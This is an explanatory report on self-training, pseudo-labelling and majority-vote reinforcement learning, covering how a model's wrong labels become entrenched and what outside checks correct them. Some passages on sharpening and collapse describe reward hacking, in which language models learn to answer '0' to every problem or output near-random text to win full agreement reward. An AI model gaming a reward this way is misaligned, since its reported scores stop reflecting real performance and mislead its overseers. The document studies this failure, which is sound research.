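# Systems that label their own training data: how their errors become entrenched, and how outside checks can correct them

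## What it means for a system to label its own training data

Semi-supervised learning methods train a machine-learning model on a small set of examples with known answers and a much larger set without them. In self-training, one of the oldest of these methods, the model fills in the missing answers itself and then learns from them. Researchers have used the idea since the 1960s to detect signals, sort text and recognise images, and more recently to train language models on mathematics problems.

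An example is one item of data, such as a photograph, an email or a question. Its label is the answer that the model should learn to give for it, such as "spam" for an email. Data that come with these answers are called labelled, and the rest are unlabelled. A classifier is a model that picks one label for each item from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score for every label on the list, often a probability between 0 and 1, and output the label with the highest score. That top probability is the usual measure of the classifier's confidence. Another common measure is the margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Both measures come from the model itself. Of the items that a classifier labels with confidence 0.95, it may get 95 in 100 right, or 70, and there is no way to tell which from the score alone.

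Labeling data takes human work. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, gave the example of web pages. A crawler could easily gather hundreds of millions of them, but a person had to look at each page to label it. Some labels take much more work, such as the structure of a protein, which can require a laboratory experiment to find.

Unlabelled data can teach a model about labels only if the way the items are distributed is related to their labels. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) state the usual assumption in *Self-Training*, which is that items close together in a dense region share a label, so the boundary between two classes should run through a sparse region. For example, if customer emails form clusters of similar wording, a few labelled emails can show which label each cluster should have, and the unlabelled ones show where the cluster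 ends. Where the assumption is false, the unlabelled data may add nothing.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company wants to find the complaints among 10,000 customer messages. An employee reads 100 of them and labels each as a complaint or not. The self-labelling loop then works as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. Train a classifier on the 100 hand-labelled messages.
2. Run it on the other 9,900, which yields a predicted label and a confidence for each.
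3. Keep the predictions whose confidence clears a preset bar, the confidence threshold, here 0.95. Say 2,400 of them do. Each becomes a pseudo-label: a label that a model, and not a person or a measurement, has assigned to a training example.
4. Train a new classifier on all 2,500 messages that now have a label of either sort.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining 7,500, and stop when no messages remain or when none of the rest clears the threshold.

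The gain comes from clues that the hand-labelled messages did not contain. For example, most of the complaints among the first 100 messages might mention a refund. The first classifier would then mark other messages about refunds as complaints with high confidence, and many of those might also mention a late courier. The second classifier could learn "courier" as a clue from these messages and apply it to messages that don't contain the word "refund".

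In step 4 the training procedure treats a pseudo-label as if it were the true label, meaning the answer that is in fact correct, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Nothing in the five steps compares the two. The balance between hand-made labels and pseudo-labels therefore matters quite a lot. In the formulation that Amini and colleagues give, the new classifier minimises

average error on hand-labelled items + γ × average error on pseudo-labelled items

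plus a penalty for complexity, where γ is a number that the designer chooses. With γ set to 1, the employee's 100 labels still carry half the weight after the first round. If the company instead pools all 2,500 messages and counts each one equally, the hand-made labels carry 4 percent.

Without a threshold, the classifier would label all 9,900 messages in the first round, the next classifier would learn to reproduce the first one, and the loop would achieve nothing. The threshold also keeps out the predictions most likely to be wrong, assuming that a classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between classes, where its confidence is low. *Investigating Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Text Datasets* (2024) describes the trade-off in setting it: a high threshold admits few items, which hardly change the model because it already predicted them with confidence, while a low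 threshold lets wrong labels in. A very high threshold also relies heavily on the confidence score, which, as Amini and colleagues point out, may be biased when it is based on a small labelled sample. The best threshold can change from round to round. Some designs replace the fixed threshold with a set share of the most confident predictions and raise that share each round.

### Who labels for whom

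*A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) sorts pseudo-labeling methods by where the labels come from: one model using one version of each item, several views of the same item, or several models. Four arrangements come up repeatedly in this report.

In the company's message sorter, one model labels its own training data. Such designs differ mainly in how fixed the pseudo-labels are. In the standard algorithm, an item that receives a pseudo-label leaves the unlabelled pool permanently. Other designs recompute the pseudo-labels during training, and some keep them soft, storing "80 percent complaint, 20 percent other" instead of the hard label "complaint". Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, used soft labels for images, updated them after every pass through the data, and found that they worked better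 than hard ones.

In a second arrangement, one network, the "teacher", produces the labels and another, the "student", trains on them. The teacher may be a finished model, trained earlier on labelled data. Arazo and colleagues describe another popular design, in which the teacher has a similar architecture to the student and its parameters are a running average of the student's over the course of training. Such a teacher changes slowly, so one bad batch of data does not immediately alter the labels, but its parameters still come entirely from the student.

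In co-training, two models label data for each other, each using a different view of the same items. In Blum and Mitchell's version, one classifier used the words on a web page and the other used the words in the links pointing to it. The phrase "my advisor" in a link suggests that the linked page belongs to a faculty member. The link classifier can label that page, and the page classifier can then learn from its text that "research interests" is a sign of a faculty page. The page classifier can also label pages for the link classifier. Blum and Mitchell assumed that either view would be enough to classify a page, given enough labels. They also proved a theorem under a stronger assumption, conditional independence, which means that among pages of the same class, the words on the page carry no information about the words in the links. The link classifier's mistakes then act as random noise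 in the page classifier's training data, and a learning method that tolerates random noise can average them out. Under these conditions, unlabelled data can raise even a weak starting predictor to any desired accuracy. Blum and Mitchell doubted that real web pages satisfy conditional independence. Some later methods drop the separate views and have two networks label the same images for each other.

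Language models needed a different approach because the answer to a mathematics problem does not come from a short fixed list. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable when they earn a reward. For each question, the model generates 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. Under this majority-vote reward, an answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not. The model trained on the test questions themselves, with the correct answers withheld. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

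### Early history, 1965 to 2013

Self-labelling is much older than the networks that now use it. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that detects an unknown pattern appearing at random in a noisy signal. The machine converges to the best possible detector when a teacher supplies the right answers. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the machine's own output. This "untaught" machine does not converge to the best detector, but Scudder calculated that it performs almost as well in any practical case, and both findings have held up fairly well.

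Thirty years later Yarowsky, in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the loop to words with two meanings. One test case was 7,538 uses of "plant", some about living things and some about factories. To label the first examples automatically, Yarowsky chose two seed words, "life" and "manufacturing", and assigned the matching sense wherever one of them occurred nearby. That gave 82 examples of the first sense and 106 of the second, and left 98 percent of the uses unlabelled. The classifier learned further clues from these examples, such as "animal" and "equipment", labelled the uses where its probability for a sense exceeded a threshold, and repeated the process. Yarowsky also used the tendency of a word to keep one meaning throughout a document. The best version of the method, which took its seeds from dictionary definitions, reached 96.5 percent accuracy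 across 12 such words, against 96.1 percent for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled text.

Yarowsky's loop could also remove labels, returning a use of "plant" to the unlabelled pool if its probability fell below the threshold in a later round. He therefore considered the process mainly self-correcting, but warned that some strong clues "may become entrenched as indicators for the wrong class".

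Blum and Mitchell tested co-training in 1998 on 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. The task was to identify course home pages. They started with 12 labelled pages, and over 30 rounds the two classifiers added at most 240 pseudo-labels. On 263 test pages, the combined error rate was 5.0 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for classifiers trained only on the 12 labelled pages. The page classifier improved more than the link classifier, whose error rate only fell from 12.4 to 11.6 percent. Blum and Mitchell noted that this was one data set and one task.

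*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) introduced the term "pseudo-label" and brought the method to deep neural networks. Lee gave every unlabelled image the class with the highest predicted probability, without a confidence threshold, and recomputed these labels at each update of the network. The weight on the pseudo-labels (γ in the formula above) started at zero and rose gradually to keep early mistakes from dominating. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 labelled images, the error rate fell from 21.89 to 16.15 percent, and to 10.49 percent when Lee first pre-trained the network without labels.

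### Why language models made it central again

For most of this history, the main reason for self-labelling was to save money. People could have labelled the other 9,900 messages, but it would have cost more than the company wanted to spend. With language models, the problem is partly whether people are able to do the labelling. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human judgement cannot keep pace with the amount and difficulty of what these models now produce. Chains of reasoning get longer, labels in specialist fields need specialists, and when a task approaches the limit of what experts can do, they may need a model's help to find the errors. Zuo and colleagues had already called large-scale annotation for reinforcement learning increasingly impractical.

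Yang and colleagues rank the alternatives from L0 to L4 by how much of the training process still needs continuing human input. At L0, a person supplies an answer or a judgement for every training example. At L1, people's criteria go into a reusable evaluator, such as a second model that has learned to predict human preferences. At L2, the reward comes from the model's own confidence, agreement among its samples, a stored reference, or the result of running a program. At L3, the system also generates its own tasks. At L4, tasks, rewards and model all develop together, while people only set aims and limits and check from outside. The majority-vote reward and program tests both belong to L2, but a program test draws on something other than the model's opinion, while agreement among samples, as Yang and colleagues note, does not independently guarantee that the answer is right.

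*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports experiments with models that answer questions about images. A model may give the correct answer, "hummingbird", in some of its samples, but if "bird" is more frequent, training reinforces "bird". After training that rewarded agreement on open-ended questions, one model was less accurate than before on five of six sets of images unlike those the models had learned from, and another was less accurate on all six.

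*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority-vote labels. The first is chance, because 64 samples may produce a different winner from the next 64. Drawing more samples reduces this error. The second is bias, where the model's most common answer is wrong and a larger vote only confirms it. The paper concludes that this bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

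The same method that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on one set of questions can make another model worse on a different set, and we cannot tell from the votes alone whether a model is getting better or worse. We therefore need to know when a self-labelling loop keeps its mistakes and what can remove them.

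## How a wrong label becomes evidence for itself

In the company's message sorter, the second classifier learned to treat "courier" as a sign of a complaint. Suppose it labels the message "Please thank the courier for carrying everything upstairs" a complaint with a confidence of 0.96. That is above the threshold of 0.95, so the third classifier trains on the message as a complaint and learns to treat "thank" as a sign of one too. It then labels other thank-you messages as complaints and is more confident than the second classifier was in the original mistake, although the employee never labelled any such message a complaint.

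An entrenched error is a wrong pseudo-label that the model is more likely to repeat in the next round, and with more confidence, because it trained on that label. Entrenched errors resemble the better-known problems of label noise and overfitting, but the usual fixes for those may not work on them.

Ordinary label noise is in the data before training starts. If the employee misreads 5 of the 100 messages, the same 5 labels are wrong in the first round and in the tenth. Careless mistakes tend to be random, so they partly cancel out as the data grow, as in Blum and Mitchell's theorem. But the mistakes in pseudo-labels come from what the classifier has already learned. Similar messages get the same wrong label, so the mistakes add up instead of cancelling out, and their number can grow with each round.

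Overfitting, in the usual sense, can happen even when every label is correct. If all the complaints among the first 100 messages happened to arrive on a Monday, the classifier might learn that Monday messages are complaints. More hand-labelled messages would fix this, because some would be Monday messages about other things. If the extra messages were pseudo-labelled instead, the error might remain, because the classifier would label those Monday messages as complaints too.

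### The loss on a pseudo-label

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy loss. For one item the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the label in the training data. When a person wrote the label, the loss falls as the classifier gives that person's answer a higher probability. A pseudo-label is the classifier's own top prediction, so p is its highest probability, and the loss falls whenever that probability rises, whether or not the prediction matches the true label.

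Suppose a classifier gives a message a probability p = 0.70 of being a complaint and 0.30 of not being one. In the standard design, one training step on the label "complaint" raises that label's score in proportion to 1 − p, here 0.30, and lowers the other score by the same amount. With a step size of 1, the probability of "complaint" rises from 0.70 to 0.81, and a second step takes it to 0.86. This improves the classifier if the message is a complaint, but if it isn't, the probability of the true label has fallen from 0.30 to 0.14. In a real network, the step also changes weights that all messages share, so similar messages move in the same direction, and some may cross the threshold for being labeled complaints.

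A confidence threshold doesn't stop a wrong label from reinforcing itself. *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual loss, in which the threshold only decides which items count. At a threshold of 0.95, the loss includes a wrong label with a confidence of 0.97 and excludes a correct one with a confidence of 0.80. The errors that get in are therefore the ones the classifier is most confident about. They are also hard to notice, because the loss on a label with a confidence of 0.97 is only 0.03. If other data later pull that probability down to 0.60, the loss on the stored label rises to 0.51 and training pushes the probability back up.

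More classes make wrong pseudo-labels more common. In the same paper, the researchers ran FixMatch, an image-labelling method, on bird photographs with a confidence threshold of 0.95. In each run, 15 percent of the photographs were labelled. As the number of species rose from 10 to 200, the pseudo-labels became less accurate and test accuracy dropped rapidly too.

### Confirmation bias

Arazo and colleagues call this problem by its common name, confirmation bias. In psychology, the term means people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. In a network, it means overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels, which makes the network more confident in them and harder to change later. Minimising the loss is enough to cause this, so the network doesn't need to have beliefs.

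One illustration uses 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, the "two moons". Each crescent is one class, and only four points in each have labels. A person could easily trace the two shapes. A small network with basic pseudo-labelling separated the classes with a straight line, which cannot follow the crescents and so puts some points on the wrong side. A straight line is a reasonable first guess from eight labelled points. But once the network has used that line to label the other 992 points, almost all of its training data agree with the line.

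Arazo and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, such as 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog. This discourages the network from predicting probabilities close to 0 or 1. The second guarantees a minimum number of hand-labelled images in every batch, the small group of images used for each update. With 500 labelled images out of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a batch of 100 would contain about one hand-labelled image. The researchers raised this to 16. The table shows the percentage of validation images the network got wrong.

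| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 hand-labelled images per batch | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

With 500 labels, basic pseudo-labelling may have been worse than no pseudo-labelling. A network trained only on the 500 hand-labelled images had a test error of 43.64 percent, but the comparison is rough because that network also had other training aids.

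Under basic pseudo-labelling, the network's certainty in its wrong predictions also rose steeply during training, and the remedies reduced it. Mixup lowers confidence in right and wrong labels alike, and the extra hand-labelled images give the true labels more weight relative to the pseudo-labels, but neither remedy identifies the wrong labels. Using too many hand-labelled images raised the error again, to 19.40 percent with 64 per batch. The remedies' effectiveness also depended on the network's design. In a different design, the same combination left an error of 29.50 percent with 500 labels, because the network fitted the wrong pseudo-labels without properly learning the correct ones. Also randomly switching off parts of the network during training and varying the colours of the images reduced that error to 10.94 percent.

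A third safeguard was a penalty for putting too many images in one class. Early in training, a network can reduce its loss by predicting the same class for everything. The penalty prevents this, but it relies on the researchers' assumption that the ten classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10.

Errors made early seem to do the most damage. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a network on the two crescents with 2, 5, 10 or 20 labelled points per class. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20, but much less accurate with 2. After about 25 of the 200 training iterations, further training corrected the wrong pseudo-labels only slightly. The researchers then grouped nearby points into clusters to get a second set of labels, and briefly added these to the network's own predictions. Over 20 runs, this helped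 more at the start of training than a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Clustering works well on simple two-dimensional data, so the experiment is better evidence about timing than about how much the method would help with real images.

### Sharpening in language models

In a classifier, the loss on a single item raises the top prediction. The majority-vote reward does the same thing to a language model's most common answer, and here the effect is simple enough to calculate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed it as part of a study of reinforcement learning without correct answers. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

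A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible responses. Training of this kind usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For any reward r, the policy that strikes the best balance is

new probability = old probability × exp(r/β) / Z

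where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With r = 1 for the most common answer and r = 0 for the rest, each round multiplies the weight of the most common answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the other weights alone, before the division by Z.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the model gives the correct one 40 percent of the time, and β = 1, so exp(1/β) is about 2.72. The wrong answer wins the vote, and its weight goes from 60 to 60 × 2.72 = 163. The correct answer keeps its weight of 40, so its share falls to 40 out of 203, or about 20 percent. Repeating the calculation gives 8 percent. If the correct answer starts at 60 percent, the same steps increase its share.

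| Round | Share of the correct answer, starting at 40% | Share of the correct answer, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 3% | 97% |

Both columns follow the same rule and differ only in their starting point. A correct answer that starts at 51 percent eventually becomes almost the only answer the model gives, while one that starts at 49 percent almost disappears. Training like this, which raises the probability of whatever answer a model already prefers, is called sharpening.

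He and colleagues prove a general version for any number of possible answers. If the most common answer stays the same from round to round and every update makes some progress towards the best balance, the share of the initial majority answer converges to 100 percent. If every round reaches the best balance, the combined share of all other answers is eventually multiplied by exp(−1/β) each round, which is 0.37 in the example. Real training makes only one update per round and covers only part of the distance to that balance, so convergence takes longer.

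The result also depends on which earlier policy the penalty refers to. In the theorem, it is the policy from the previous round, so the model can move a little further each round. If the penalty always referred to the original model, the majority answer's probability would settle at 80 percent in the example. But that would limit the damage only if β were fairly large. With β = 0.1, the same formula puts the probability above 99.99 percent.

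To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 sampled responses per update. At the first step, the most common answer made up 7 to 15 percent of responses, depending on the problem. The most common answer to each problem stayed the same throughout training, and after 50 steps it made up 98.5 to 99.8 percent of responses. Four problems is a small sample, and training on one at a time removes the influence that problems have on each other in an ordinary run.

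A second experiment used 25 single problems and a different reward, the model's confidence in its own text. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In the other three, the model's default answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the response with the highest reward usually happened to be correct, even while the default answer was still wrong. Training therefore strengthens the answer that the reward favours, which is not always the model's default answer.

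Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had already proved a similar proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. They showed that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training proceeds, which they call model collapse. If that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking, meaning the model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

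They also give an example in which the model answers "0" to every mathematics problem. All of its samples agree, so every one earns the full reward. The sharpening theorem doesn't cover this case, because "0" was probably not the most common answer to most of the problems at the start. But a model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on some of them can change its answers to others until the majority answer changes. Giving one answer to every problem is an easy way to make the samples agree, just as putting every image in one class is. A majority-vote reward has no counterpart to the assumption that classes are equally common, which guards against that shortcut with images.

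To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues base the reward on the reasoning as well as the final answer. They measure how often, partway through its reasoning, the model already assigns its eventual answer the highest probability among the candidates. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, the average was 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Voting does not use this helpful information, but the measure still depends on the model's own probabilities, so a model that reasons steadily towards a wrong answer would score well.

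### Why more votes do not help

Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error, chance and bias. Generating more answers to each question makes chance errors exponentially less likely, but it does not reduce errors from bias, so it is not enough to keep a model's errors from becoming entrenched.

If each sample has a 40 percent chance of being correct on the earlier two-answer question, a pseudo-label from a single sample is wrong 60 percent of the time. The majority of 25 samples is wrong about 85 percent of the time, and the majority of 65 samples about 95 percent. Larger votes make the pseudo-label worse here because the correct answer is less likely to win them by chance. If each sample instead has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the same figures are the chances that the label is right.

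Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can win without a majority. If it has a 40 percent share, it wins when the other 60 percent is spread over many different mistakes, but loses when a single mistake accounts for 45 percent. A model can therefore be wrong most of the time and still produce good pseudo-labels if its mistakes are scattered.

More samples do help a vote identify the model's most probable answer. If that answer has a share of only 7 percent, the result of a vote among eight samples is nearly random, and training may reinforce a different answer. When Wang and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 samples per question on a set of competition problems, the larger votes gave steadier labels and steadier gains. But neither more samples nor more questions remove the bias. One term in the paper's upper bound on the trained model's error is the share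 of questions on which the most probable answer is wrong, and adding questions or samples doesn't change that term.

One of their runs shows what happens when that share is close to 100 percent. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on AIME25, a set of 30 hard competition problems, without the correct answers. Almost all of the pseudo-labels were wrong from the start. During training, the average share of samples that agreed with the most common answer rose to nearly 100 percent, while accuracy fell to zero. The drop in accuracy was small because the model started at 0.8 percent, or about 8 correct answers in 960 attempts. The rise in agreement matters more because it also happens in successful runs, so the votes alone would not have shown that this one was failing.

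Once all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the error can become permanent. The training method in this study compares responses that match the pseudo-label with responses that don't, so when every response matches, the question drops out of that part of the training. Wang and colleagues also added a cache, which stores the model's responses to a question the first time they are unanimous. If a later vote goes to a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead. With another model and an easier set of problems, the cache raised the final accuracy from 56.3 to 58.4 percent because it kept the model from forgetting correct answers, but it would also preserve a unanimous wrong answer.

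The paper's main method makes more cautious updates when the vote is divided, and it matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test. But a divided vote is a sign of chance error, and the method does not make updates more cautious when a confident majority is wrong. On AIME25, the small model collapsed under this method and the three others the researchers tried. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger model from the same family, started at 6.1 percent on the same 30 problems, and ordinary majority-vote training raised it to 17.4 percent.

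## When self-labelling corrects errors and when it compounds them

Yarowsky's loop, co-training and majority-vote training all worked well in at least some tests, which would be unlikely if training always entrenched wrong pseudo-labels. Training on a wrong label pushes a model towards repeating it, but the labels on other items also affect the model's answer, because it uses the same weights for every item. Whether the loop corrects an error depends largely on whether those other labels share the error or counteract it.

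### Clusters and neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) proved that a network can become more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learns from. The proof assumes that training fits the network to the pseudo-labels and also penalises it for giving different answers to neighbouring items. Two items are neighbours if slight changes to each, such as cropping a photograph or altering its colours, could make them identical.

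The data must also meet two conditions. One is separation, which means that hardly any items have neighbours in another class. The other is expansion, which means that no small part of a class is cut off from the rest of it. Formally, for every set V that makes up no more than a certain share of its class,

share of the class in V's neighbourhood ≥ c × share of the class in V

up to a maximum of 1, where c is greater than 1.

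Suppose 5 percent of the complaints in the message sorter have the wrong label, and c = 4. The neighbourhood of these messages then contains at least 20 percent of all complaints. Subtracting the mislabelled 5 percent leaves correctly labelled neighbours that make up at least 15 percent of all complaints. To give neighbours the same answer, the network must go against the labels of either the 5 percent or the 15 percent, and it contradicts fewer labels by going against the 5 percent. The correct labels therefore override the wrong ones, even though nothing in the data marks which are which.

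This fails when the errors form an isolated pocket. Suppose the thank-you notes about couriers resemble each other but no other messages, and the classifier has labelled all of them complaints. The pocket's neighbourhood is then just the pocket itself, so c is 1 and no correct labels are nearby to outvote the wrong ones.

The theorem is hard to apply to a particular data set. Expansion has to hold across all the items that could occur, rather than within the training sample, where real images are too far apart to be neighbours. To see whether this condition is realistic, Wei and colleagues used an image-generating network, because they could search everything it could produce. Typical misclassified images had correctly classified neighbours among the network's possible outputs, while the nearest of 100,000 training images were much further away. The same test would be difficult to run on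 customer messages.

The penalty for putting neighbouring points in different classes also matters. The two crescents in Arazo and colleagues' illustration seem to meet both conditions, yet basic pseudo-labelling drew a straight line through them because its loss included no such penalty.

Amini and colleagues describe a proof for linear classifiers with two classes. If the first classifier is good enough and there are enough unlabelled items, self-training finds the true boundary with fewer labelled items than training on labelled items alone would need.

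### When the model does not fit the data

Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003) showed in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models* that more unlabelled data can also make a classifier worse, even where more labelled data would make it better. A mixture model assumes that each class produces items in a simple pattern, such as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The usual way to fit one to partly labelled data is to estimate each item's class, refit the model and repeat, which is much like a self-labelling loop with soft labels.

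Labelled and unlabelled items pull the model towards the same solution if the assumed pattern is right, but can pull it in different directions if the pattern is wrong. Suppose the company fits a two-group model to its messages, and the messages differ most in length. The 100 labelled messages pull the two groups towards "complaint" and "other", while the 9,900 unlabelled messages pull them towards "long" and "short", the two groups that best describe the messages as a whole. Another 100,000 unlabelled messages would make the model more stable, but with the wrong division. If all the messages were labelled, even this badly chosen model would still group them by whether they were complaints.

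Cozman and colleagues attribute the harm to bias, which more unlabelled data can increase. By contrast, more votes left the bias unchanged in Wang and colleagues' analysis.

### Rise and fall in language models

It is less clear what the clusters and neighbours would be for mathematics problems, so the evidence on language models comes mainly from training runs. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems with a majority-vote reward, drawing 32 answers to each problem. They tested it on problems from other competitions. Peak accuracy was about double the original model's with each training set, and with two of the sets it matched the peak the same model reached when trained on the true answers.

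The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, most of them from a website for competition training. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with true answers. After 400 to 600 steps it began to fall, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Accuracy also eventually fell when training ran for more than two passes through one of the other sets.

This is collapse, in which continued training on self-made labels makes true performance fall steeply. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is the shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' example, and a model that keeps training is likely to find it if solving the problems is harder. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems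 with true answers to decide when to stop training.

A model's reasoning can stay correct even when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. It then gave "0" as the final answer to both questions, and both responses earned the full reward.

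He et al. tested whether a better reward or better settings would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five rewards that come from the model itself: majority vote and four measures of confidence. Each run improved at first and later got worse, but the failures differed. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word led to repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. The runs that used majority vote or a measure called self-certainty declined most slowly. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through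 the data.

Rewording the questions may delay the drop in accuracy. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority-vote accuracy dropped sharply on three Qwen models, but stayed stable when the reward also used votes on a rephrased version of each question. A rephrased question is a kind of neighbour, so the method resembles the penalty in Wei and colleagues' theorem. But a model that answers "0" to everything would also give the same answer to rephrased questions, so the method does not remove the shortcut.

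### The starting model

The time to collapse depends heavily on the model. In He and colleagues' runs on DAPO, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is the same size as Qwen2.5-1.5B but had already trained on worked solutions, and more than 80 percent of its rewards remained correct throughout.

He and colleagues measured this with the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1 percent of the majority-vote rewards agree with the rewards that the true answers would give. Across seven models from three families, it ranged from 14 to 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up collapse. Models that collapsed later also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. The test used 1.19 billion tokens (pieces of text) for all seven models, while training them with true answers used 6.66 billion.

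The proposed explanation is that both results depend on how often the model's preferred answers are right to begin with, which fits the sharpening theorem. Seven models is a small sample, though. He and colleagues also say the measure needs no true labels, which seems inconsistent with its definition, because checking whether fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are correct requires the true answers to at least some of the training problems.

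### Small training sets and wrong votes

Two of He and colleagues' experiments are hard to explain by looking at one problem at a time. In the first, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The middle column below is calculated from those numbers.

| Problems in the training set | Times the model trained on each problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
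| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | about 38 | Reward rose while correctness fell |
| 2,048 | about 9 | Same |
| 8,192 | about 2 | Same |
| 16,384 | about 1 | Same |

When He and colleagues repeated the runs with three random seeds, the models trained on 32 problems never collapsed and those trained on 512 always did. Simple overtraining would have produced the opposite pattern, since the stable models saw each problem most often. With 32 problems, the model also stayed closer to its original policy. The KL divergence after 600 steps was 0.057, about half the value with 512. The researchers suggest that the model learns a few separate facts from a small set without changing its general behaviour.

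The second experiment used 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer to them was wrong, usually by a wide margin. At most one or two of the pseudo-labels were correct in the early steps, and none were after 100 steps. Accuracy still improved on two sets of competition problems outside the training set.

Something similar happened when the model trained on six problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward that mostly favoured wrong responses. Two other problems went from wrong to right. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had also corrected both of those test problems when it trained on them directly with the same reward. They may have been easy to fix.

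### Why wrong votes can give useful updates

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for gains like these. Each problem in a batch (here, 256 problems) contributes a gradient, the change to the weights that would raise the reward on that problem. Training then updates the model once, using the sum of these gradients. Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's output on a problem comes from that problem's own gradient, and found it was less than 1 percent in batches of 64 to 128 problems.

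A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and what matters is how the errors add up. If gradients have a typical length of 1 and an average cosine of ρ with each other (a cosine is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions), the length of the sum of B gradients is

√(B × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ))

With true labels, ρ was as high as 0.022 in the main model, Qwen3-4B-Base. At that value, the sum of 256 unit-length gradients is about 41 units long, compared with 16 if their directions were unrelated. For the errors that majority voting introduces, ρ was at most 0.0004 at the start of training, about the same as for a random reward, so 256 of them would add up to about 17 units. As the batch grows, the useful part of the summed gradient therefore grows faster than the part that comes from errors.

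The first training batch had 76 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and at least one sampled answer was right. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82 percent of them. Across five models, the average majority-vote update pointed in the same direction as the average update from true labels, within the margin of error.

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, they took correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of them. In one version they chose the rewards at random. In the other they reversed the rewards of the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. The table gives the cosine between the resulting average update and the one from true labels. (Values slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

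| Share of rewards reversed | Chosen at random | Chosen by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When 30 percent of rewards are wrong at random, the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly, whereas if the same share are wrong for a common reason, it moves slightly in the wrong direction. This is Blum and Mitchell's distinction between random and systematic mistakes, measured here in the weights of a language model.

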